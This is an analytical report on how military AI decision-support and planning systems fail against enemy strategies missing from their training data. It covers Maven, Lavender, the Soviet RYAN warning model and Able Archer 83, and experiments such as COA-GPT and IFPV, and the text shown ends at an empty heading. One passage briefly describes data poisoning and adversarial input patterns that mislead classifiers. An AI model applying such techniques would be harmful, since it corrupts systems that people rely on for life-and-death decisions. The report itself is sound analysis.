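# How military AI decision-support systems cope with enemy strategies absent from their training data

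## What these systems do and what counts as a new strategy

A military decision-support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions that a person then makes. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, keep track of units, draft plans and estimate what an enemy will do next. Most recent systems rely on machine learning, so their behaviour is learned largely from past wars, exercises, simulations, imagery and written doctrine. This material carries assumptions about how an enemy behaves. Enemies often have good reason to behave differently, and a system trained only on the old behaviour may then give bad advice that looks much like its good advice.

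*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the 1970s, when developers built them as elaborate decision trees and added expert knowledge by hand. Training on data has since replaced much of that handwork. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines modern systems by six functions: they take in many sorts of data, generate insights for particular users, let users build their own displays, automate the steps that follow a decision, share their store of knowledge, and connect directly to other military software. Generating insights is the main function that involves a view of the enemy. The paper's example for a senior commander is a system that highlights unusual enemy behaviour, assesses the risk and suggests a response, which requires some picture of usual behaviour.

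### Decision support, autonomous weapons and present use

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human input at the time, whereas a decision-support system leaves that step to a person. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers the first but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action (possible plans for a force). Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think this gap rests on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. In their worked example, analysts receive a ranked target list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, pick a target, and ask for strike options. The target prepares to move, so they ask again, and the system offers a plan with a larger blast radius. People decide at every stage, but they choose among options the software has already framed.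 If the enemy is doing something new, the person best placed to notice it sees the situation after the software has sorted the information.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the tasks of these systems into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy units, planning includes choosing artillery targets and matching weapons to them, and prediction includes early warning that a state is preparing for war. Commercial products often do all three. The tasks depend on assumptions about the enemy to very different degrees. Software that maps tanks needs a model of what a tank looks like, while software that warns of war needs a model of how a government behaves before it attacks, and there are few examples from which to build one.

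The best-known system in use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. Maven began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage. By April 2026, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it combined satellite imagery, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, picked out possible targets and gave commanders options for striking them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven, 20 people in one Army corps did the targeting work in 2022 that had needed 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. According to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

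Much of that growth came with the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. By July the US commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, so the continued attacks do not prove that Maven misjudged a new strategy. One of those officials, Steven Feldstein, said the systems were meant to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring victory.

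Ukraine runs a system named Delta, and Clearview AI has offered the country its facial-recognition software. In Gaza, Israel has used Gospel to find buildings and other structures to strike and Lavender to rank people by the likelihood that they pose a threat. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Wood and colleagues report that it scores people on features such as messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Those features amount to an adversary model, which is a system's description of the enemy's aims, means and habits. A displaced civilian who moves every few weeks scores higher on the address feature than a fighter who stays at one address.

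### How a model learns, and what it learns from

A machine-learning model is, roughly, a formula with a very large number of adjustable values. To build one that recognises tanks, developers gather thousands of images and label each with the right answer. The model produces a guess, and a training procedure measures the error and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the guesses are mostly right. The model recognises tanks because its values fit the examples, not because anyone wrote down what a tank is.

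In its basic form, this procedure reduces the average error over all the examples, so common situations count for more than rare ones. If five of 10,000 records of past enemy manoeuvres show a feint from the sea, a model that gets only those five wrong is 99.95 per cent accurate. The developers would probably be pleased with that score, which would hide the model's failure to get any example right of the one manoeuvre that might decide a campaign.

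A system's training distribution is the range of situations in its training data and how often each one occurs. In this report, a novel strategy is enemy behaviour that is missing from that distribution or very rare in it. Novelty therefore depends on the system, and a strategy that every staff college teaches can still be new to a model whose training data leave it out.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it is used in. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. They also cite models of shopping, traffic and supply chains that began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give a military example, an image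 classifier trained to find tanks in winter or European scenes that must then find them in a desert.

Failures of this kind are hard to manage because they often occur without any visible sign. Classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers, partly because many of them have to choose from a fixed list of answers whatever the input. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the armed forces generally still lack tools that detect such failures automatically or warn the operator.

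### Three kinds of unfamiliarity

*NovPhy* (2023), a paper on testing AI systems in unfamiliar physical settings, gives the definition of novelty from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Under this definition, a situation is novel if it violates a stated or unstated assumption in a system's model of the outside world, including other agents. Navy researchers later began mapping military surprises onto a formal hierarchy from the same programme. For most purposes, three rough categories are enough.

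The mildest case is familiar enemy behaviour under new conditions, as with the tank in the desert, where only the background has changed. More data from the new setting will usually help, provided somebody realises that the setting is new.

A strategy can also be new because it combines known moves in a new way. In August 2026 US forces struck launchers on Iran's Larak Island. The Maritime Executive's *US Pre-empts Iranian Rocket Deployment of Sea Mines in Strait of Hormuz* identified the likely target as Fajr-5 artillery rockets carrying sea mines. The rocket dates from the 1990s, and sea mines are far older. A system that had learned to associate mine-laying with speedboats, and rocket launchers with bombardment, could recognise both objects and still miss the purpose of combining them. Human analysts had more reason to expect the method, since Iran had shown it in an exercise in January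 2025.

The hardest strategies to handle involve moves, weapons or aims that the system cannot represent. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (2023) illustrates the difference with chess. A chess program can evaluate an unfamiliar bishop move, but not a new piece with its own rules, because it has no symbol for the piece and no way to work out what it can do. Similarly, a planning tool that scores the enemy only on ground held cannot represent the aim of giving up ground to provoke an overreaction, so it will record an enemy who does this as losing.

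A known missile with a longer range is hard to place in this division, and the Iran war provided an example. On 20 March 2026, according to US, British and Israeli officials, Iran fired two ballistic missiles at Diego Garcia, an Indian Ocean island with a joint US-British base. The island is about 4,000 kilometres from Iran, roughly twice the maximum range Iran had declared. Iran denied the launch. According to The Moderate Voice's *How far can Iran's ballistic missiles reach*, one missile broke up in flight and US defences appear to have destroyed the other. According to the same article, there is no evidence of a new type of missile, and a modified existing one is most likely. An expert quoted in Ynet's *Even Finland* suggested a Khorramshahr, a missile already in Iran's arsenal, with a relatively small warhead.

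On that reading, the launch looks like a new combination of an old missile and a lighter load. But the answer depends on what a given system stores. If a planning tool calculates range from engine, fuel and payload, it can compute the longer shot, and an analyst could find it by asking what happens with half the warhead. If the tool instead lists the Khorramshahr with a fixed range of 2,000 kilometres and draws a circle on the map, it shows no missile threat to a base outside the circle, and no input short of an actual launch would change that. The longer shot is a routine variation for the first tool, but the second cannot represent it. The three kinds therefore classify a strategy relative to a particular system, and it makes little sense to ask how novel a weapon is without asking what the software could have represented.

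The 2,000-kilometre limit was also a matter of policy, not engineering. Iyer and Mezzofiore (2026), in *Iran launched missiles at US-UK military base in the Indian Ocean*, quote the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who said that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had imposed it in 2017. Khamenei died in the opening strikes of the war. A database that listed the limit as a property of the missile had in effect recorded his policy as a technical constraint. The longer range was also imaginable before the attack. In The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's strike attempt on Diego Garcia reveals missile range*, Lewis recalls an earlier estimate that an Iranian space rocket might fly 4,000 to 5,000 kilometres as a missile, although another expert in the article insists that nobody had guessed at such a range.

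### Attacks on the software, and plain bad data

A strategy is new to a system when the enemy does something that the training data do not contain. This can happen even when nobody has tampered with the data and the sensors work. Attacks on the software itself are a different problem. In data poisoning, an enemy corrupts the data from which a model learns. An enemy can also make small changes to an input, such as painting a pattern on a vehicle, to push a classifier towards the wrong answer while a human observer still sees a vehicle. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the same distinction. They list poisoning and spoofed sensor data as adversarial compromise, and treat separately a system that performs poorly against irregular tactics after its developers rewarded it for agreeing with existing doctrine.

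The distinction affects which remedies can work, because inspecting a dataset may turn up planted records but cannot add records of something that has not happened yet. Decoys are a borderline case. A wooden missile launcher is a real object that the camera records accurately, so it seems better to count decoys as enemy behaviour, and as a novel strategy only where they are rare in the training data.

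Outdated information is also a separate problem from new enemy strategies. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings. If those reports are right, the strike did not result from a new enemy strategy.

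### Why an enemy is harder to predict than the weather

Weather changes too, but forecasters cope with it reasonably well. Probasco and colleagues attribute this to a long record of observations, dense instrument coverage, and physical laws that scientists understand fairly well. Even so, forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Data on war are much scarcer. There are hundreds of recorded cases, at most, of an event such as an uprising. Enemies also try to hide their most valuable capabilities, so the training data over-represent what they have been willing to show.

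A deeper difference is that an opponent, unlike a storm, can change course in response to a forecast. Probasco and colleagues approach this through the game of rock, paper, scissors. Suppose an opponent has played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A model trained on those rounds will recommend paper. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points a round. If the opponent notices and switches to playing only scissors, the same recommendation loses one point every round. The model described the past correctly, but acting on its description gave the opponent a reason to change.

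Adaptation in war can also be less deliberate. The Maritime Executive calls the mine-carrying rocket inefficient and suggests that Iran turned to it because laying mines from speedboats had become difficult. US forces hit the rocket launchers in August. In late November they destroyed an unmanned boat that was trying to lay mines in the strait, according to the US military statement in Yeni Safak's *CENTCOM says US destroyed Iranian unmanned vessel trying to lay mines*. The boat may have been a direct response to the loss of the rockets, but that is a guess. Either way, a model trained on data from when Iran laid mines by speedboat would have been out of date twice within a few months, partly because of US success.

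An enemy is still partly predictable, because fuel, geography and weapon stocks limit what it can do. Probasco and colleagues accept predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a missile already in flight will land, but they are much more sceptical of software that forecasts choices.

### Scope, data and the person at the screen

Their advice to commanders is a framework with three headings. Scope concerns what a system is for and whether anyone has tested it for that use. Testers can check a tool with a narrow scope, such as one that works out which ground a sniper can see. A chatbot that identifies units, analyses intelligence and drafts plans has a broader scope, and its users will tend to give it tasks that nobody has validated. Data concerns whether the training material supports the system's conclusions, given how old it is, who collected it and what it leaves out. Human-machine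 interaction covers how operators understand the output, including automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement.

In one of their examples, a screen could display a 90 per cent chance of an uprising, or it could state that unrest followed within some number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators. The arithmetic could be identical, but the second wording lets a reader ask whether the present case resembles the past ones, which it does not when the strategy is new. The remedies they recommend also concern people: criteria for when to use a system, qualified operators, repeated certification of units, safety officers and records of failures. These may limit the damage from a wrong adversary model, but they do not add the missing behaviour to it.

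The questions to ask about any particular system, then, are where its assumptions about the enemy came from, what happened when they were wrong, and whether its output gave users a chance to notice.

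## RYAN: a Soviet warning model built on the Second World War

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. The model came into use in 1979 and was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most writers shorten this to RYAN, which is also the name of the worldwide spying effort the KGB launched in 1981 to look for signs of such an attack.

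Specialists decided what RYAN should count and how much weight each item should carry, rather than training the model on data in the modern sense. It is still a useful case because later investigators could partly reconstruct the KGB's assumptions about the enemy from those decisions. Such assumptions are harder to find in a learned model's parameters.

Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review that the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote for the White House. The US government released it in 2015 with many passages censored. The board had not seen the individual data elements, and it presents much of its description as secondhand.

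### How the model worked

According to the board, the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer. Military and economic specialists then built a database of about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

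The program reduced all of this to one number, which rated the Soviet Union on a scale where the combined power of the United States was fixed at 100. The experts thought that a score of 60 would make the country safe from an American first strike and that 70 would give a desirable margin. Below the critical level of 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. Some KGB officers at first expected technological progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports.

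If the reading was a simple ratio, as this description suggests, it could fall without any Soviet loss. For example, if Soviet power stayed at 60 units while American power grew by a third from 100, the reading would drop from 60 to 45. An American economic boom would then have moved the number towards the danger line, as a new American missile would, by an amount that depended on the weights.

### The inference, premise by premise

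On its own, the reading was an estimate of relative strength. The KGB turned it into a warning of war by reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If the United States gains decisive superiority, it is likely to attack.
2. Superiority can be measured and expressed as a single number.
3. The factors that decided the Second World War show what to measure.
4. So when the number falls far enough, an attack is close.

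The claim that superiority can be measured held up fairly well, at least on the direction of change, because the Soviet Union was falling behind. US intelligence later ran simulations that approximated the model, and the board concluded from them that Soviet forces caught by surprise could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required.

The reliance on the Second World War looks weaker. Industrial output and manpower matter much less in a missile exchange that might be over in an hour than in a war that lasts four years. A quarter of 6,100 warheads is still about 1,500, which would deter most attackers however large their economies were. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff and one of the gloomiest officials in Moscow, wrote in September 1983 that the defending side would always keep enough nuclear weapons to inflict "unacceptable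 damage" in return. If he was right, it is hard to see why a reading of 40 should have been critical.

The premise that a superior United States would attack failed outright. There was evidence against it before anyone wrote the software, since the United States had been the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had not attacked the Soviet Union. A reading of 45 was far below the level that the experts called safe, though it had not crossed the critical line, so the model arguably never gave its final warning. But the Soviet position kept deteriorating until the state broke up in 1991, and the United States still did not attack.

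Better data would not have exposed the mistake, because the program estimated only strength. The analysts made their own assumption about what the Americans would do with that strength, and they could update all 40,000 elements every month without testing it.

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, privately gave a different account of American aims. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German files with commentary, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer quote him as saying that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, and that they wanted superiority so that they could "checkmate" the Soviet Union without fighting. He added that he might be wrong. On his view, a falling reading meant that Moscow should expect political pressure, perhaps a great deal of it, but not missiles. The model would have produced the same 45 whether the Americans intended to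 attack or only to apply pressure, and the KGB's scheme did not allow for an enemy that got far ahead and then did not attack.

### Why the last war had such a hold

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study written for the CIA, traces much of the KGB's approach back to Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. Stalin had received many accurate warnings but chose the more comfortable interpretation, then blamed his intelligence services. Fischer suggests that Stalin's successors reacted by adopting an explicit worst-case method.

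One surprise attack was little to build on, but a model trained on data would have had no examples to learn from, because no nuclear power had ever launched a first strike on another. The developers would have had to use data from some other war, much as the assumed enemy in today's planning software comes from simulations and doctrine.

### A catalogue of 292 indicators

Alongside the computer model, the KGB compiled a list of visible signs that might precede an attack. *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) counts these signs among the model's 40,000 factors, but Fischer, in his commentary on the East German files, finds no evidence that the services ranked them or gave them numerical weights. It therefore seems better to treat the list and the model as separate tools, though they shared a name and both reflected the fear of an attack.

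A KGB catalogue from November 1984 contains 292 indicators under five headings: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The indicators extended to the White House parking lot and the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives, according to Schaefer and colleagues. By 1986 the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, reported that it could cover 226 of them, or 77 per cent, to varying degrees. That figure measures how much the Stasi could watch, not how many signs pointed to war. Because the indicators had no weights or ranking, an officer had no rule for deciding how many would indicate an attack.

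Some indicators were sensible, such as activity at missile depots. Others came from mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent thinks and acts like oneself. Fischer's examples are the stockpiling of oil and the mass slaughter of cattle, which is how the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would itself have prepared. East German officers also had to look for prominent people suddenly moving into secure accommodation, at a time when their own government was building bunkers for its leaders.

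The KGB's London station had orders to monitor the price of donated blood, on the theory that hospitals would stock up before a war. As Fischer points out, British blood donors are unpaid, so there was no price to monitor. Before the German invasion, he writes, Soviet military intelligence had similarly tracked mutton prices in occupied Europe, expecting them to fall when the German army slaughtered sheep for winter coats. Hitler planned to win before winter, so he did not order the coats. The indicator relied on him preparing for the kind of war Soviet officers thought he would have to fight.

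### The reporting loop

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence, called RYAN a vicious circle. Moscow told its stations abroad what to look for. The stations sent whatever they could find that matched, often without context or a source. Moscow treated the matches as confirmation, became more worried and asked for more.

The board gives several examples from London. In March 1984 the head of the station had an officer send Moscow a report, taken from a British newspaper, on a cruise missile exercise. It arrived as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. When the station passed on news of a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled out the report for praise. The London officers who worked on political reporting for RYAN still sent the material, although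 none of them believed that an attack was imminent and two complained to their chief that Moscow had it wrong.

From February 1983, the KGB required stations to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which might have slowed the circle. In a statistical model, such negative reports would count as evidence against an attack. But the London station often failed to file its regular reports, and some of the missing ones would presumably have contained nothing alarming. This filled the record with positive signs, making it a poor basis for forecasting any rare event, and more computing power would not have corrected the problem.

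Gordievsky was long the main Western source on RYAN, so this account warrants some caution. Two other former KGB officers later confirmed that the alert existed, and Schaefer sees some circular reasoning in the East German files as well.

### Able Archer 83

Military exercises were especially hard for a system like this to interpret, because a realistic rehearsal for war produces many of the same signs as preparation for war. Able Archer was an annual exercise in which NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November and tested new release procedures. It also simulated moving forces from normal readiness through the stages of alert, whereas earlier exercises had kept them at general alert throughout.

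In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Nate Jones matches several catalogue entries to Able Archer and to the larger manoeuvres around it. American aircraft had flown 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence, participants put on protective gear against simulated chemical attacks, and NATO used a new message format for nuclear orders. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the catalogue dates from a year later and may partly record what the KGB had noticed during the exercise. A cable from February 1983, before the exercise, is better evidence. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, Moscow was already telling its officers that an attack might come under the guise of manoeuvres. Mirror-imaging probably played a part too, since Soviet war plans had long included a pre-emptive attack on NATO launched from a large exercise.

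The board describes the Soviet reaction as unparalleled in scale. Air units halted all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and some aircraft stood at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this and recommended against raising American readiness. A higher American alert would have given Soviet watchers a real sign to report. The board calls his decision fortunate but ill-informed.

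### How real the scare was

The board had little doubt that Able Archer worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. Soviet documents published since then give this view some support. The National Security Archive cites a Soviet defence minister who said publicly that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment, and a retired general who recalled that his missile forces went on combat alert. The Archive found no evidence that a launch was imminent.

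*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020), the main sceptical account, argues that RYAN was nowhere near operational in November 1983 and that the Warsaw Pact watched Able Archer calmly. The East German files fit part of this account. The KGB created its central RYAN division only in July 1984, and the Stasi did not start systematic collection until 1985. Fischer adds that an American researcher asked several senior Soviet officials about the exercise and none had heard of it. Others doubt that the fear was sincere. War on the Rocks (2021) quotes Robert McFarlane, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the president saw the reports in the context of a Soviet campaign against new American missiles. *Able Archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed* (Jones, 2017) cautions that details of many Soviet military actions remain censored and may show greater danger, but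 censored evidence cannot settle the matter for either side.

In 1984 Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether the Soviet leaders were really afraid or were making propaganda. The National Security Archive later answered "both", which is probably the best answer. Fear among some leaders is well documented, but the evidence that Able Archer brought the world close to war is weaker.

There is even less evidence that software caused the fear. The board thought that a numerical model might have appealed to leaders who had nearly all trained as engineers, but it could not say how much the model influenced the Politburo. It found no link to military plans and no contingency plans based on the model's readings. Blank goes further, writing that the superpowers came near accidental war largely because Moscow relied on the model's predictions. The model may have made Soviet leaders more afraid,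 or it may mainly have expressed their existing beliefs as a number.

### Weighing the unlikely explanation

The board directed its sharpest criticism at American analysts. In May and August 1984 they told the president, in nearly identical words, that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Americans also engaged in mirror-imaging. McFarlane found it hard to believe that Moscow could fear an American first strike, because he knew the idea of launching one was preposterous.

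As a remedy the board proposed comparative risk assessment. Analysts would set out each major explanation of the evidence and give it two weights, one for the probability that it is correct and one for the damage that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The board named three explanations for Soviet behaviour but gave no figures. With invented ones, the calculation might look like this:

| Explanation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Product |
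|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Propaganda to stop new US weapons | 60% | 1 | 0.6 |
| A power struggle in the Kremlin | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Genuine fear of an American attack | 10% | 100 | 10 |

An analyst who had to choose one explanation would choose propaganda as the most likely, but one who used the table would also tell the president that genuine fear deserved the most attention. With these estimates of harm, the probability of genuine fear would have to fall below 0.6 per cent before its product dropped below the other two. The result depends heavily on those estimates, and anyone can make a chosen danger dominate the table by assigning it a large enough harm.

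The KGB could have used the same arithmetic to justify its own alarm. If an American attack had a probability of 1 per cent and missing it would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 1, which seems a good reason to take precautions. But if the precaution is a pre-emptive strike, it would also do 100 units of harm if no attack was coming. The probability of that mistake is 99 per cent, so the expected harm is 99. The method is safe only if analysts also count the harm of acting on a false explanation. The board considered this for the American side and judged that wrongly treating Soviet leaders as frightened would have been unlikely to raise the risk of war.

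The method can also weigh only explanations that somebody has thought of. If no analyst has imagined what the enemy is doing, that explanation has no row in the table and receives no weight. In 1984 analysts had thought of the relevant explanation, since the May estimate conceded, deep in its text, that the Soviet fear might be genuine.

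## Automated planning tools: how an assumed enemy enters the training data

The KGB's specialists set RYAN's weights by hand. In planning software that learns from data, assumptions about the enemy come less directly, from the records, simulations and scores that the developers choose, and the developers may never write those assumptions down. The software proposes or compares courses of action for a commander, and every comparison requires an assumed enemy.

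*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes a design for automating the whole planning process and explains where enemy doctrine enters at each step. The three work for South Korea's defence ministry, Inha University and the government's Agency for Defense Development. They have not tested the design, and they note that secrecy makes it hard to tell how far working systems have advanced. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) does provide test results, from an earlier experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a language model wrote plans for a simulated battle.

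### The staff work behind the software

In the Korean design, as in most armies, planning has four stages. The staff analyse the mission, develop several plans, test them in a wargame and recommend one. Meanwhile, intelligence officers carry out intelligence preparation of the battlefield, in which they define the area, study its terrain and weather, assess the enemy's capabilities and work out the enemy's possible plans. Park and colleagues take these steps from a US Army manual, *ATP 2-01.3* (2019, revised 2021).

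The assessment of capabilities produces a doctrinal template, a diagram of how the enemy would arrange its units for a given operation if terrain and weather did not constrain it. Analysts base it on the enemy's doctrine, training and observed habits. They then fit it to the actual terrain and derive possible enemy plans, which they rank by likelihood. Under the manual, they must develop at least the most likely plan and the one most dangerous to their own side. The commander approves a plan optimised against the most likely enemy plan, with contingency options in case the enemy does something else.

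The Army concedes in the same chapter that nobody can predict which plan the enemy will choose. It illustrates this with *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's story of the Boer War, in which a Boer intelligence officer considers how 50 British soldiers might defend a river crossing. He thinks they will probably dig in near the crossing or fortify the village above it. They could also hide in the riverbed, which would break every rule of British doctrine. He keeps this option on the list because it would be so dangerous, and he asks for scouts to check. The manual process can therefore include an enemy who ignores doctrine, if an officer thinks of the option and has time to write it down.

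### How the 2026 design fills in the enemy

Park and colleagues would generate the template by training models on enemy doctrine. In their example, the doctrine puts command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery on reverse slopes, the sides of hills that face away from the opponent. The software shifts the template to fit the terrain and adds the units sensors have found. A generative model then estimates the positions of undetected units. The finished map shows observed units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines.

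A staff has to assume something about unseen units, so the dashed lines marking their estimated positions are useful, but the estimates will tend towards doctrine because of how the model learns. Park and colleagues suggest a generative adversarial network, in which one model is trained to produce examples that a second model can't distinguish from real training examples, while the second is trained to tell them apart. If the training examples are doctrinal layouts, this process penalises a map that puts the artillery somewhere unusual. A few observed units in unusual places might pull the estimate away from doctrine, or the model might arrange everything else in the nearest familiar pattern. Unless the wargame also records which positions were estimated, it will treat these guesses as real enemy units.

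Park and colleagues propose generating the enemy's plans with the same model that writes friendly ones, provided it has learned enemy doctrine. Similarly, *ATP 2-01.3* tells human staffs to treat an enemy plan as valid only if it passes the five tests they apply to their own plans. One test is whether the plan is acceptable, meaning roughly that the gain justifies the losses and risk. The manual notes that an enemy may choose to accept risk, but an officer, or a model trained on officers' work, could easily reject a plan that sacrifices a brigade for political effect because their own army would never approve it. The KGB made the same mirror-imaging mistake when it looked for slaughtered cattle.

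The software then plays several friendly plans against the most likely enemy plan and compares them on probability of success, expected damage and reliability. It also estimates how threatening each enemy plan would be. But the wargame that determines the recommendation does not necessarily include the most dangerous enemy plan, which American staffs must always develop.

### Records and labels

Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study of the problems particular to defence, divides the data these tools need into data that exist, data that existed but that nobody saved, and data that developers must create through simulations, fleet exercises or wargames. The surviving data are unlikely to be a fair sample of war, since a force with many sensors and good archives leaves far more behind than a militia does. In exercises, a friendly unit usually plays the enemy, and if its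 officers follow written doctrine, a model trained on the exercise learns that doctrine.

People also have to label the records. Park and colleagues would train the wargaming model on "optimal" plans, selected through tactical discussion, doctrine and historical combat data. But whether a plan is optimal depends on the enemy it is used against. If the officers who chose it had a doctrinal opponent in mind, their label adds that assumption to the training data, even if the record contains no information about the enemy. The assumption would be hard to remove later because there is no entry to correct.

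Reports from real battles have other distortions. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the count and played down their own losses to please their superiors. A model trained on those reports would learn that the enemy was taking terrible losses and should be close to collapse.

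### COA-GPT and its scripted enemy

When records are scarce, developers use simulations, and someone must program the enemy force. Goecks and Waytowich used a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. On their map, called TigerClaw, 16 friendly units must cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Game units with altered range, damage, speed and health represent real equipment. A "Siege Tank", for example, represents an Abrams.

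The game's standard AI controls the enemy. Its ground units move to fixed positions covering three crossings and fire at whatever comes within range, while its one aviation unit flies a fixed patrol. As scripted, the enemy never demolishes a bridge or falls back to draw the attackers into a trap.

The planner was GPT-4 Turbo, a language model long since surpassed, or a related version that could also read images. It received the mission, the terrain, excerpts from military doctrine and the exact coordinates of every unit on both sides. It then gave each friendly unit one order, which the unit followed for the whole battle. Plans earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost or pulled back over a bridge.

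Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans for each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version had a higher average score than all the earlier AI methods, one of which had needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's mean score over 15 attempts. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, probably because, unlike them, it could not change its orders during the battle.

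These are good results for a planner that needed seconds and no training on the map, but they are little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar enemies. The game is mostly deterministic, as Goecks and Waytowich note, so the variation in scores came mainly from differences between the plans. The 50 runs were therefore closer to five tests than to fifty, all against one enemy plan. The human feedback also suited that enemy. Its two standard instructions were to send both friendly aviation units against the single enemy one, and to send a scout to one bridge while the other ground forces split up to attack the two artillery units. Some of the improvement that followed must have come from knowing where this particular enemy would be.

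COA-GPT did not learn from the simulator, so its assumptions about war came from doctrine excerpts and the text its language model was trained on. Goecks and Waytowich expect it to adapt to new forces and terrain without retraining, which is plausible, but they left testing this to future work. They also call their simulated enemy simplistic and want a future one to have intentions and strategies. Gallitelli objects that the system assumes a fully visible world without accidents or misinformation. He warns of "tactical overfitting", in which plans fit the simulated world perfectly but fail outside it.

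### What changes when the enemy reacts

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Zhengzhou University in China, compares testing against a scripted opponent to target practice. The researchers built an opponent, based on a language model, that predicts where the attacking aircraft will go and moves its defences to meet them. They ran seven attack plans against both this opponent and a simpler one that made no such predictions.

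Average success fell from about 71 per cent against the simple scripted opponent to 60 per cent against one that reacts, but the drop was uneven. The plan that did best against the simple opponent fell from 84 to 53.3 per cent, level with the worst, while two others lost less than five points. The paper gives 100 runs as its standard, but 100 runs cannot produce a success rate of 53.3 per cent, so the sample sizes are unclear. Small differences therefore mean little, though a fall of about 30 points is harder to dismiss. The ranking of the plans changed, so a commander who chose the top plan from the easier test would have chosen one of the weakest against an enemy that reacts.

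A learned opponent also depends on assumptions. When Huang and colleagues trained theirs in the ordinary way, it defended worse than the simple opponent, and one plan's success rate rose from 62 to 90 per cent. They suspect that decoys misled it. The opponent defended much better after they made errors about bombers count for more in training than errors about fighters. That works as long as the bombers are the main threat. The opponent had also learned all its predictions from the same simulator, so an attack that the simulator could not produce would be new to it too.

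A simulator's physics can rule such attacks out. In this one, the chance of a hit at distance *d* is

*p* = *p*₀ × (*α* + *β* × (1 − *d*/*R*)), where *α* + *β* = 1,

up to the weapon's maximum range *R*, and zero beyond it. If *p*₀ is 0.8 and *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the chance falls from 80 per cent at no distance to 40 per cent at the limit, and one metre further out it is nothing. That is reasonable for a gun whose range everyone knows. For a missile like the one Iran apparently fired at Diego Garcia, a planner trained here would learn that the safest place to put a base is just outside a circle that may be wrong.

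### The score as an assumption

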